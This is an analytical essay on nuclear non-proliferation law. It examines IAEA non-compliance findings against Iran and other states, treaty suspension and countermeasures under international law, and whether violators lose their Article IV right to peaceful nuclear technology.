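| Iran | Under investigation in 2009 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2005 |
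| South Korea | No | Yes | No | No | None |
| Egypt | No | Marginal | No | No | None |

Carlson dates the finding against Iran to 2006, when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, but the Board made the finding in September 2005. Egypt's entry is marginal because its scientists irradiated and dissolved very small quantities of uranium and thorium but never separated any plutonium or uranium-233, which could be used in a weapon.

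South Korea made fissile material in secret, but the Board did not find it in non-compliance. Romania and Libya both cooperated, and the Board still found against them. South Korea and Egypt differ from the rest in showing no sign of a weapons purpose and no plan to produce more material. The Board therefore seems to consider a state's purpose even though it rules only on compliance with the safeguards agreement. This gives some support to the conditional reading, because a state found in non-compliance has usually done much more than file reports late.

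However, Carlson reconstructed this pattern himself and chose his factors knowing how each case had ended. The Board has never adopted them as a rule. Australia suggested guidelines in 2004, while the Board was dealing with South Korea and Egypt, and many members were interested. Five years later the Board had not adopted any, and in 2022 Carlson was still complaining that "non-compliance" had no agreed definition.

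Critics have a simpler explanation, that the Board spares America's friends. South Korea is an American ally and Egypt has long received American military aid, while Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran were all on bad terms with Washington when the Board first took up their cases. Romania doesn't fit this theory as well. By 1992 it was seeking closer ties with the West, and the communist government that had done the secret work had fallen in 1989. The Board still found Romania in non-compliance, but it told the Security Council that the report was for information only, so Romania was spared the consequences.

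The usual reply is that the South Korean and Egyptian cases were small, that neither country was running a weapons programme, and that both governments helped to resolve the matter. Carlson attributes their failures to poor training, regulators who lacked independence and a weak safeguards culture. That account is plausible for Egypt but less convincing for South Korea, whose scientists had produced fissile material without declaring it. Carlson also thinks that failing to declare an enrichment or reprocessing facility is so serious that the Board will conclude diversion is the most likely explanation. Whether the South Korean work was a laboratory experiment or something closer to an undeclared facility is a matter of judgement, and governments friendly to South Korea are likely to judge it leniently.

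Iran also benefited from political leniency for a while. In Carlson's view, it was clear in 2003 that Iran was in non-compliance, but governments feared that a finding would drive it to stop cooperating or leave the NPT. According to Findlay, the Bush administration pressed the IAEA's staff to use the word "non-compliance", expecting this to send the case to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want the word used yet. Lawyers for Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General, told him that he could decide whether and when to use it, and that it meant the same as "breach" and "failure to comply". In November 2003 he reported that Iran had committed "breaches of its obligation to comply", and the Board used the same language. The Board did not say "non-compliance" for almost two more years.

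The date on which a state is officially found in violation depends partly on diplomacy. In 2003, delaying the finding against Iran was useful because it gave the Europeans time to negotiate a suspension of enrichment. This dependence on diplomacy would be harder to defend if a finding automatically ended the Article IV right. Iran's right would then have lapsed in September 2005 because talks had broken down, although the Board had known about the breaches since 2003.

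Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wanted to limit the Board's discretion. In *Exposing nuclear non-compliance*, he proposed general Security Council resolutions that would apply to any state in non-compliance, and he thought it essential to first make clear what counts as non-compliance. Carlson calls this approach rigid. He shares the concern about politics but replies that the Statute requires the Board to exercise judgement, which need not be political. Both arguments have merit, and which matters more depends on the consequences of a finding. Some inconsistency is tolerable if a finding only leads to more inspections. But if it takes away a right that Article IV promises "without discrimination", the Board would have to treat similar cases alike, and nobody can check whether it does without an agreed definition of non-compliance.

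### The findings against Iran

The Iranian case began in 2002 with allegations that the country was building undeclared nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Squassoni notes that consensus was then the norm, and that several states wanted to keep the matter at the IAEA in Vienna. The Board put off its report to the Security Council until February 2006. The Council then ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions when it did not.

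After the nuclear agreement of July 2015, the IAEA completed its inquiry into whether Iran had once worked on a nuclear weapon. In December 2015 the Director General reported no indications of such work after 2009, though he found some of Iran's innocent explanations for earlier work implausible. Findlay explains that the Board closed its consideration of the question without declaring everything resolved. Most of the evidence that Iran broke Article II therefore concerns things it did long ago.

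A new dispute began in 2019 over uranium particles that inspectors had found at places Iran had never declared. Between June 2020 and November 2024 the Board adopted five resolutions telling Iran that it was "essential and urgent" to cooperate, which is the language of paragraph 18. On 31 May 2025 the Director General issued the report that would be the basis for the next finding, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). He concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, three sites that had been part of an undeclared, structured programme until the early 2000s. Iran had then kept material or contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad until 2018, and the IAEA did not know where it had gone after that.

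On 12 June 2025, the Board adopted a resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that uses both legal routes. The Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material constituted non-compliance under the Statute. Separately, it found under the safeguards agreement that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion to weapons. It again deferred reporting Iran to the Security Council. Nineteen members voted in favour, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and eleven abstained.

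The Board therefore found against Iran for stonewalling. It expressed concern about the old programme and Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium, but did not find that Iran was making or seeking a weapon.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in during the twelve-day war. Whether a safeguards breach can ever justify such an attack is a question of treaty law and the UN Charter. By the end of June, the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information about the bombed sites and the uranium. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement with the agency on how inspections would resume (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities were hit again (Al-Monitor, 2026).

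On 10 June 2026, the Board adopted another resolution on Iran by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. In the resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board "recalls" its non-compliance finding of 12 June 2025 and regrets that Iran has not remedied its non-compliance "over the past 12 months". The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) wrongly dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the strikes.

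The date matters because Iran's main defence is that war has made inspections impossible. The Board first found against Iran the day before other countries began bombing it, and the finding concerned six years in which only Iran could have kept inspectors out. The defence is therefore relevant only to what the Board added later about the missing access and the unverified uranium.

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger opposed it. The Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council* adds that one member did not vote. In 2016 Findlay observed that support for findings of non-compliance was steadily declining, and attributed this partly to a split between Western and Non-Aligned members. The vote to report Iran drew more support than either finding against it, so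 the decline has not continued, although it is easier to vote to report an existing finding than to make one.

The four sponsors presented the vote as a duty under the Statute. A statement published by the UK government (2026) calls reporting a "mandatory obligation" and says that the Board deferred it in June and again in September 2025 to give Iran time to change course. Deferring a mandatory obligation for more than a year is hard to explain, except that the Statute sets no deadline. Iran, China and Russia replied in a joint statement the same day that the decision "lacks a legal basis". This is a weak objection to the report itself, because under the Statute the Board "shall report" non-compliance once it has found it.

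Iran has a stronger argument when it challenges the finding itself. In November 2026 its mission in Vienna called the Board's findings "ultra vires", meaning beyond its legal powers, in a message quoted in ABNA's *Iran says normal IAEA safeguards cannot resume after attacks on nuclear facilities*. Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (2012) had made a similar argument, accusing the agency of judging Iran by the wrong standard. But the 2025 finding is about undeclared material. If Carlson is right that the duty to accept safeguards covers all material, the Board was entitled to ask about it.

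In its next report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. This is a larger gap in the agency's knowledge than the one behind the 2025 finding, which arose from traces at undeclared sites. Inspectors now also cannot account for material they used to measure regularly, some of which may be under rubble. It includes Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, which by an IAEA yardstick is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

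Iran's mission in Vienna repeated in a note that Iran has not suspended its safeguards obligations, and argued that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. The mission added that the United States sits on the Board and would learn whatever Iran told the inspectors. This fear has some basis, because the model agreement requires the IAEA to protect confidential information but allows it to give the Board specific details about a state's safeguards.

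The claim about wartime is less convincing. Carlson points to paragraph 76(d) of the model, which covers unusual circumstances that limit access, such as a major safety problem. The state and the agency must then promptly arrange another way for the inspectors to do their job. No state had invoked the paragraph by 2022. Carlson counts a state as refusing cooperation only if it makes no good-faith effort to find such alternatives. Iran has let inspectors visit the undamaged power reactor at Bushehr, which counts in its favour. But it has not given the agency an updated account of its nuclear material, which it could write without entering a collapsed tunnel. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told them about shortly before the June 2025 war, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

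When the Board met again on 18 November 2026, the Director General, Rafael Grossi, proposed "gradual, technical steps" to bring inspectors back. Iran, China and Russia issued another joint statement, which Al-Manar's *Joint statement at IAEA Board of Governors sets firm precondition* reproduces in part from Iranian media. The three states said inspectors could fully return only if the attacks ended, all threats were removed and there were credible assurances that neither would recur. The Board had set its own terms in June 2025, requiring Iran to explain the uranium particles, reveal where the missing material is and give inspectors access. The agency's staff can report the matter as closed only after Iran meets those terms. The Board cannot give Iran the assurances it wants, since they would have to come from the United States and Israel.

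## What treaty law allows after a breach

The IAEA Board can find a state in non-compliance and report it, but the NPT sets no penalty for violators, so other governments have to rely on general international law to justify their response. Under the law of treaties, parties may stop performing a treaty that another party has seriously broken. Under the law of state responsibility, an injured state may temporarily suspend a different obligation it owes the violator, to press that state to comply.

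### Suspending or ending the treaty

The main rule on broken treaties is Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980). Like the convention's rule on later agreements, Article 60 applies to the NPT only as customary international law, because the convention covers only treaties that states concluded after it entered into force in January 1980.

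In a 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice described the Vienna Convention's rules on breach as in many respects a codification of existing custom. South Africa had governed Namibia under an international mandate until the UN ended the mandate because of South Africa's violations. The convention's detailed deadlines are less likely to be custom. When Cuba joined the convention, it declared that the rules on termination and suspension also apply to its earlier treaties, according to the United Nations' list of parties and reservations, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

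Under Article 60, a breach is "material" if a state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds, or if it violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". Article II of the NPT is clearly such a provision, and Article III very probably is too, since without inspections the parties could not tell whether the others were complying with Article II. The definition depends on how important the provision is, so on a literal reading even a late inventory report might be a material breach of the NPT. Lawyers disagree about whether a small violation of an essential provision is enough.

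The IAEA Board judges only whether a state has complied with its safeguards agreement, so a finding of non-compliance does not prove a material breach of the NPT. Ford, in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, writes that the IAEA has no power to find violations of the NPT, and that governments must make this judgement individually or together. He thinks it would be "a dereliction of duty" for them not to make it.

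If the breach is material, the other parties may unanimously agree to suspend the treaty in whole or in part, or to terminate it, either only between themselves and the violator or among all parties. They don't need the violator's consent, although the violator can block the final document at a Review Conference. But all 190 other parties would have to agree, and in September 2026 Russia and China voted against even reporting Iran to the Security Council.

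A party "specially affected" by the breach may act alone, but only to suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. A neighbour within range of the violator's missiles is the obvious example. Suspension would gain it little, because it would still owe all the other parties its promise not to make nuclear weapons.

If a treaty is one in which a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party", any other party may suspend it "with respect to itself". Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, since a state gives up a weapon on the understanding that its rivals will do the same. The NPT resembles them, although a hidden laboratory in Asia seems unlikely to radically change the position of a distant state such as Paraguay. If the NPT does qualify, a party could suspend its own duties under Article II and lawfully answer a neighbour's secret weapons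 programme with one of its own, a result that few people who want to punish violators have in mind.

Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party that wants to suspend or end a treaty must first notify all the others in writing, describing the measure and giving its reasons. It must wait at least three months, unless the matter is especially urgent. If nobody objects, it may go ahead. If any party objects, as the violator surely would, the two sides must look for a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one within twelve months, either side may start conciliation under the convention, though Russia, China and Cuba reject this procedure.

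A state can also lose its right to act on a breach if it delays. Under Article 45, a state that knows about a breach but accepts by its conduct that the treaty remains in operation can no longer rely on that breach. Most governments have known about Iran's early violations since 2003 and have continued to treat it as a full party, so they would probably have to rely on more recent violations.

A state accused of a violation can also use Article 60. Joyner (2012) describes Iran's complaint that Western powers have denied it peaceful nuclear energy and failed in their duty to help. If that failure were a material breach, Iran could claim a right to suspend its obligations towards those powers, perhaps including those under Article III. Each side would then treat the other as the violator, and no court automatically has jurisdiction to decide between them.

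### The freedom that suspension leaves in place

Under Article 72 of the convention, suspending a treaty releases the states concerned from performing it towards each other and otherwise leaves their legal relations unchanged. Suspension removes duties and cannot create new ones, so it cannot by itself oblige a violator to stop enriching uranium.

If the other parties suspended only paragraph 1 of Article IV, the violator would lose the saving clause that begins it, which is a rule about how to interpret the treaty. An article published by the Arms Control Association calls this kind of clause a common feature of multilateral agreements. The violator would still be as free to enrich uranium as India, which has never had the protection of Article IV, because no general rule of international law forbids enrichment without an Article IV right.

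Suspending or terminating a treaty can remove a state's freedom to act only if that freedom came from the treaty. South Africa's authority over Namibia came from the mandate, so it had no right to stay once the mandate ended. A state's freedom to build centrifuges does not come from the NPT. Even if Spring was right to describe the Article IV right as "granted" by the treaty, cancelling that right would not make the treaty prohibit enrichment.

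A supporter of the conditional reading could reply that states gave up part of this freedom when they joined the treaty. In his debate with Joyner, Ford argued that non-nuclear-weapon states had waived any claim to the right for any period in which they violated Articles I and II. But a waiver removes the violator's protection without forbidding it to enrich, so a duty to stop would have to come from the treaty itself. Suspending Article IV, paragraph 1 might make it easier to argue that Article II already prohibits some nominally peaceful work. But it would be odd if the meaning of "manufacture" in Article II changed whenever a party suspended a clause in Article IV.

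Suspending the whole treaty would be worse because it would also suspend Articles II and III, which require the violator not to make nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. If one party did this, the violator would still owe those duties to the other 189 parties. But if all the parties did it, they would release the violator from both treaty duties.

The safeguards agreement might survive a suspension of the NPT, because it is a separate treaty between the violator and the IAEA. It would be less likely to survive termination. Ford explains in a note that the standard agreements depend on the state being an NPT party, unlike an older type that covers particular material and plants. He wants the older type to take effect automatically if a state withdraws.

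Paragraph 2 does not raise this difficulty because, as Goodman notes, it establishes obligations as well as rights. Article 60 permits partial suspension, so the parties could suspend these obligations towards a violator and leave Articles II and III in force. The violator would lose its claim to cooperation, but inspectors would keep their access. France's 2004 proposal would have had much the same effect. A supplier may not need Article 60 to refuse a sale, since paragraph 2 does not oblige any state to make a particular sale.

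### Countermeasures

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. In a draft commentary from July of that year, the International Law Commission (2001) describes countermeasures as otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state takes to make another state end a violation and repair the damage. Unlike suspension under Article 60, a countermeasure leaves the treaty in force. The injured state is still bound by its obligation but is excused for not performing it.

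Many responses to a violation need no special legal justification. A government may impose an embargo or end voluntary aid unless it has agreed not to. The International Law Commission calls such unfriendly but lawful acts "retorsion". A state has to rely on the law of countermeasures only when its response would otherwise breach an obligation, as when it freezes assets that a treaty protects.

In the 1970s, France refused to let an American airline change to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast. The United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal accepted the suspension as proportionate, although it was not an exact equivalent of the French refusal. The International Court of Justice was stricter in 1997, when it held that Czechoslovakia had acted disproportionately by diverting the Danube after Hungary broke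 a treaty on a joint system of dams.

A countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, taking into account how serious the violation is. Its purpose must be to bring about compliance rather than to punish. The injured state must first demand compliance, then announce the measure and offer to negotiate, though it may act sooner if it urgently needs to protect its rights. It must, as far as possible, choose a measure it can later reverse, and it must end the measure once the violator complies.

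These conditions rule out forfeiture as a countermeasure. A permanent loss of the Article IV right would continue after the violator had opened its sites and accounted for its material, even though it would then have done everything the countermeasure was meant to induce. A temporary halt to nuclear cooperation fits the conditions much better.

A state that takes a countermeasure judges for itself whether a violation has occurred, but it "acts at its peril", because if it is wrong, it has itself acted unlawfully. This rule partly answers Iran's objection to penalties based on allegations, but Iran would still need a court with jurisdiction over the accusing state to use it.

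Countermeasures affect only what the injured state owes the violator, so they do not create a duty to stop enriching either. Such a duty would have to come from the violator's own obligations after a breach. The violator must end the violation, repair the damage and, under Article 30 of the Commission's articles, offer guarantees against repetition if the circumstances require them. The duty to offer guarantees is probably the best legal basis for asking a past violator to pause enrichment, since inspectors have already missed its secret work once. But the violator could offer wider inspections instead, and a guarantee would probably never have to include giving up a declared plant permanently.

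It is also unclear which states may take countermeasures over a nuclear violation, the problem that opens Happold's *The ‘Injured State’ in Case of Breach of a Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2012). Under Article 42 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state counts as injured if the violator owed the obligation to it individually. If the violator owed the obligation to a group of states, a member counts as injured if the breach specially affects it or radically changes the position of all the others. So if the NPT resembles a disarmament treaty, every party might be able to take countermeasures. Otherwise, only the violator's neighbours and perhaps its likely targets could.

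The remaining parties could still demand that the violation stop. The International Law Commission left open whether they could also take countermeasures on behalf of the group, having found only a few examples, mostly involving Western governments. Western governments have since added to these examples, notably by freezing Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, but lawyers still disagree about the legal basis.

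In one of the Commission's examples, a government did claim that another had forfeited a treaty right. European states banned Yugoslav flights in 1998 because of the crisis in Kosovo, although Britain's aviation agreement with Yugoslavia required a year's notice. British officials doubted the ban's legitimacy and at first planned to give the notice. They then stopped the flights immediately, saying that President Milošević had "forfeited the right of his Government" to insist on the notice. Yugoslavia called the measures unlawful.

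The precedent is weak because Britain justified the forfeiture on "moral and political grounds" rather than legal ones. Yugoslavia also lost only something Britain owed it, and kept its freedom to fly aircraft over its own territory, which is closer to a state's freedom to run its own nuclear plants.

*Countermeasures to Ensure Compliance with Nuclear Non-Proliferation Obligations*, a chapter in a book on non-proliferation law, treats countermeasures as still available despite the IAEA's procedures. This seems right, since states that accept IAEA inspections have not agreed to give up every other response. Members of the World Trade Organization, by contrast, need its authorisation before they retaliate over a breach of its rules.

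Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state's withdrawal from a treaty does not affect obligations that arose beforehand. If Iran withdrew from the NPT, it would remain responsible for earlier breaches, though it would no longer owe the other parties new declarations under Article III.

### Would a lost right make an attack lawful?

Under Article 50 of the International Law Commission's articles, countermeasures may not involve the threat or use of force. The UN General Assembly had already declared in 1970 that states must refrain from "acts of reprisals involving the use of force". Bombing a plant would also fail the test that countermeasures be reversible, and the Commission warns that irreparable damage could amount to punishment.

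Forfeiting the right to peaceful nuclear technology would not by itself entitle other states to attack a state's nuclear facilities. The UN Charter protects a state's territory from attack whether or not the state has a right to do what it is doing there. A government that makes chemical weapons, for example, may have no right to run the factory, but other states still need a separate legal basis for bombing it, usually self-defence or authorisation by the Security Council. *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) lists self-defence separately from countermeasures.

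Some governments have argued that self-defence can justify striking a nuclear site before an attack is imminent in the traditional sense. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike and recognised Iraq's "inalienable sovereign right" to a peaceful nuclear programme. But the IAEA Board had not found Iraq in non-compliance at that point, so the case does not directly show how the Council would treat a confirmed violator.

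The United States made the broader argument in its 2002 National Security Strategy, which called for adapting the concept of imminent threat to modern weapons and adversaries. A secret nuclear weapon could do enormous harm with little warning, so a state that waits for clear signs of an attack may wait too long. In June 2025 the United States told the Security Council that its strikes on Iran were collective self-defence, meant to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity and stop it from getting and using a nuclear weapon.

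The concern about warning time is serious, but the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Extending that right to cover a possible future weapon would let states attack on uncertain intelligence about another government's intentions. When the strikes began, the IAEA Board had not found that Iran was seeking a weapon.

The argument also depends on the danger a state poses, not on forfeiture, and a state outside the NPT can be just as dangerous without having violated anything. A safeguards violation may be evidence of hostile plans, but losing a treaty right would add nothing to that evidence. Israel is not a party to the NPT, so no party owes it duties under the treaty, and it could not invoke Article 60 or take countermeasures over a breach. Sokolski calls Israel's 2007 bombing of a covert Syrian reactor, then still under construction, a "vote of no confidence"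 in IAEA inspections, which is a political explanation for the strike rather than a legal justification.

### A reactor, a declared plant and a secret laboratory

Marovia is a hypothetical non-nuclear-weapon state with a power reactor that runs on imported fuel under safeguards and an enrichment plant that it built itself and declared to the IAEA. Inspectors then learn that its scientists have been enriching undeclared uranium in a secret laboratory. Nobody yet knows whether they were working on a weapon.

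| Rule | Reactor | Declared enrichment plant | Secret laboratory | How long | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles II and III of the NPT | May run under safeguards | May run under safeguards, unless it serves a weapon | Must open to inspectors, and must stop any weapons work | While Marovia is a party | The Board on the safeguards agreement, each party on the NPT |
| Suspending cooperation under Article 60 | May lose foreign fuel and help | May lose foreign parts and help | May lose foreign parts and help | No fixed limit, but the parties must leave resumption possible | All the other parties together, or in some cases one party |
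| Suspending paragraph 1 of Article IV | No duty to close | No duty to close | No new duty | No practical effect | The same parties |
| Countermeasures | Pressure through withheld obligations | The same pressure, but no direct duty to close | Pressure to open the site and repair the breach | Until Marovia complies | Each injured state, at its own risk |
| Force | Not lawful as a response to the breach | Not lawful as a response to the breach | Not lawful as a response to the breach | Does not apply | The attacker must show self-defence or Council authorisation |

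Marovia's supplier could stop delivering fuel and still accept that Marovia has a right to run the reactor. If the two governments have a separate fuel agreement, suspending part of the NPT would not release the supplier from it. The supplier would need a clause in that agreement that lets it stop deliveries, or it would have to justify stopping them as a valid countermeasure. The reactor could keep running on the fuel it already has, often for a year or more. Cutting off its supply might backfire by giving Marovia a better civilian reason to enrich uranium at home.

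The enrichment plant is the hardest part of Marovia's program for other governments to restrict. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* explains that the treaty is usually interpreted to permit even highly enriched uranium, provided that the state does not use it in weapons. Marovia built the plant itself, so foreign governments may have little to withhold. They would have a stronger case if they found that the plant had supplied the laboratory with uranium or machines for a weapon, because Article II would then forbid that part of the plant's work. Without such evidence, they could ask Marovia to pause enrichment as a guarantee against further secret work, but Marovia could offer more inspections instead.

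Marovia must declare the laboratory's uranium and let inspectors examine the site. If the work was peaceful, the laboratory might be able to continue it under safeguards, and other states would have to end their countermeasures once Marovia had repaired the breach. If the scientists were making a weapon, they would have to stop permanently, whether or not Marovia had forfeited any right, because Article II prohibited the work from the start.

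Governments could disagree at every stage. One supplier might believe that the laboratory was making a weapon and stop cooperating, while another accepted Marovia's explanation and sold the country fuel. Governments that wanted a binding order to shut the enrichment plant in the meantime would have to go to the Security Council.

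## What violators have lost, and how some regained it

Marovia is invented, but the IAEA Board has found six real states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. How other governments treated these states is evidence of how those governments understand Article IV. If they thought a violation ends the right, they would probably have treated all of a violator's nuclear work as unprotected, and someone would later have had to restore the right. If they thought the right survives, they would probably have left some of the work alone and simply lifted their measures once the state complied.

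### Help that the IAEA withheld

The IAEA gives its members experts, training and equipment for uses such as cancer treatment, crop research and nuclear power. Boureston and Lacey's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* describes this programme as the practical implementation of Article IV. It also notes that the programme treats NPT parties and other IAEA members alike, so India and Israel are eligible too. A state receives this help because it belongs to the IAEA, so it could lose the help without losing anything the NPT gave it.

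The IAEA's Statute makes it harder to suspend a state's membership rights than to suspend assistance. The state must have "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement, the Board must recommend suspension, and two-thirds of the members voting in the General Conference must approve it. Goodman writes that the IAEA has suspended membership privileges in cases of non-compliance, but he doesn't name the states.

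The IAEA Board suspended non-medical help to North Korea in June 1994, after the North Koreans unloaded a reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium they had made. North Korea left the agency three days later, so the suspension did not bring it back into compliance.

In November 2006, Iran asked for help with a heavy-water reactor it was building at Arak. Boureston and Lacey report that the reactor could have produced about nine kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for one or two bombs. The Board turned down the request, or "shelved" it, according to a news report they cite, and Iran kept building the reactor. The Security Council had not yet imposed sanctions, so the Board was relying on its own discretion over which projects to support.

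A month later, on 23 December, the Council adopted resolution 1737. It limited IAEA technical cooperation with Iran to food, farming, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes, along with some work on light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, then reviewed 55 projects open to Iran. After his staff had screened each activity, he recommended that 33 projects continue, 10 stop and 12 go ahead only in part. His report, *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007), bases the cuts on the UN Charter, which requires members to carry out the Council's decisions through the international agencies they belong to.

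The projects that continued included cancer drugs, a test for foot-and-mouth disease, a study of the groundwater around Tehran and the safe start-up of Iran's first power reactor, at Bushehr. Those that stopped included planning for future power reactors and the use of radiation to treat cables and heat-shrinkable plastics. The cable project seems unlikely to have helped Iran build a bomb, but the Council's list of permitted purposes did not include industry. ElBaradei was therefore applying the Council's wording rather than deciding which of Iran's activities were peaceful.

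The exception for light-water reactors is hard to reconcile with forfeiture. If Iran had lost its whole right to peaceful nuclear energy, the Council had no obvious reason to let other countries help Iran finish a nuclear power station. Russia began delivering fuel to Bushehr in December 2007, and the reactor started supplying electricity in 2011, years when Iran was defying the Council's order to suspend enrichment.

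World Nuclear News' *IAEA cuts Iran technical aid* reported that before the Board decided on the cuts, the United States and France wanted deeper ones and the Non-Aligned Movement opposed them. Cuba, Indonesia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela complained that other governments were using the programme as a political tool. The Board still adopted ElBaradei's list by consensus on 8 March 2007, according to DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007). The governments that opposed the cuts presumably saw little point in resisting what the Council had already made binding. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, told the Board that Iran rejected the Council's interference in the agency's technical affairs, according to Dawn.

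Boureston and Lacey conclude that the rights in Article IV "can be and have been taken away" from a state in non-compliance, citing these cuts as their example. But Iran lost help with particular projects, which no state can demand under Article IV, and it lost most of that help because of a Council order. Boureston and Lacey also suggest that the IAEA revise its guidelines to say explicitly that only states that meet their NPT and safeguards obligations may receive help. This revision would hardly be necessary if non-compliance already ended a state's entitlement. The limits on help to Iran lapsed in January 2016, when the relevant part of the 2015 nuclear agreement took effect, and returned with the other UN sanctions in September 2025.

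### The argument over a power station for Syria

In November 2008, the IAEA's Board considered Syria's routine requests for help with eight projects while the agency was still investigating the suspected reactor that Israel had bombed the year before. Nobody objected to the seven projects that concerned medicine or farming. According to Ynetnews' *IAEA governors at odds over Syria bid for atom aid*, the eighth was a $350,000 study of whether and where to build a nuclear power station. The United States, France and Canada argued that the investigation alone made it inappropriate to approve the study.

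ElBaradei replied that withholding aid because of unproven allegations was "not part of our statute", Dawn reported. Arms Control Wonk's *Can the IAEA Suspend Assistance to Syria?* (2008) quotes him reminding the governors that the claims about Iraq's weapons had been "proven bonkers" after a terrible war. The Statute largely supports him. It allows the Board to suspend aid if a state is found in non-compliance and fails to correct it, and it forbids the IAEA to attach political conditions to aid that are incompatible with the Statute.

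Western governments could answer that Syria was asking for a new project, and that before the Board approves a project under Article XI of the Statute, it must consider several listed factors and "such other matters as may be relevant". An open investigation into a secret reactor is surely relevant to a request for help with a power station. Refusing a new project is also milder than cutting off an existing one. But refusal would still be a penalty based on an accusation, which is what Iran and the Non-Aligned states fear.

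The Board approved the study after three days of deadlock, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves technical aid to Syria*. The compromise recorded that "a number of states expressed strong reservations", as Nuclear Engineering International reported, and called for close scrutiny of the project, according to Voice of America. The IAEA has since confirmed that Syria was building a reactor at the bombed site, so ElBaradei's principle protected a guilty government. This probably did little harm, because a feasibility study contains little that would help anyone make a bomb.

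### What suppliers will not sell

Nuclear suppliers can act without the IAEA Board or the Security Council, because each government controls its own exports. In 2005 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on a procedure for suspending sales to states in non-compliance, although each member still had to decide for itself. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Handl, 2010) notes that governments discussed the same penalty at a conference in Paris in March 2010.

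In June 2011 the group adopted a more specific rule, under which members agreed not to authorise sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the buyer is a party to the NPT and in full compliance with it. The rule also excludes a state if the Board is considering an IAEA staff report that the state has breached its safeguards agreement, or if the Board has told it to do more to comply or to build confidence. A state can therefore become ineligible before the Board has found it in non-compliance. It becomes eligible again if the Board or the Security Council decides there are adequate assurances of its peaceful purpose.

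The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines on enrichment and reprocessing sales are the clearest example of a nuclear benefit that depends on a good record. They come close to the test of full compliance that Ford proposed in 2005. But they cover only those two technologies, and a supplier may still sell reactor fuel or medical equipment to a violator under the group's other rules. The guidelines are not legally binding. They also bar enrichment and reprocessing sales to India, which had broken no NPT obligation because it never joined, and India complained that they weakened the exemption it had received in 2008. As with any other sale, suppliers can refuse without deciding whether the buyer has lost a right.

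### Iraq's nineteen years

The Security Council went further with Iraq than suppliers can, because it stopped nuclear work inside the country. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium for a bomb, and on 18 July 1991 the IAEA Board found it in non-compliance. Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire, already required Iraq to give up all material usable in nuclear weapons, which is more than the NPT requires.

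In resolution 707, adopted on 15 August, the Council condemned Iraq's safeguards violations and said that they violated its NPT commitments, a judgement that the Board does not make. The Council also demanded that Iraq halt all nuclear activities except the use of isotopes in medicine, agriculture and industry. The halt was to last until the Council determined that Iraq was complying fully with the Council's resolutions and the IAEA determined that Iraq was complying fully with its safeguards agreement.

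The Council did not declare Iraq's Article IV right lost, though this was the time to do so if governments had ever wanted to. Iraq had lost a war, the IAEA had evidence of a weapons programme, and the Council had just found a violation of the treaty. The Council instead issued an order with a condition for ending it, and did not withdraw the recognition of Iraq's right that it had given after the Osirak bombing. The order exempted isotopes, so hospitals and farms could continue the nuclear work that was least useful for a weapon.

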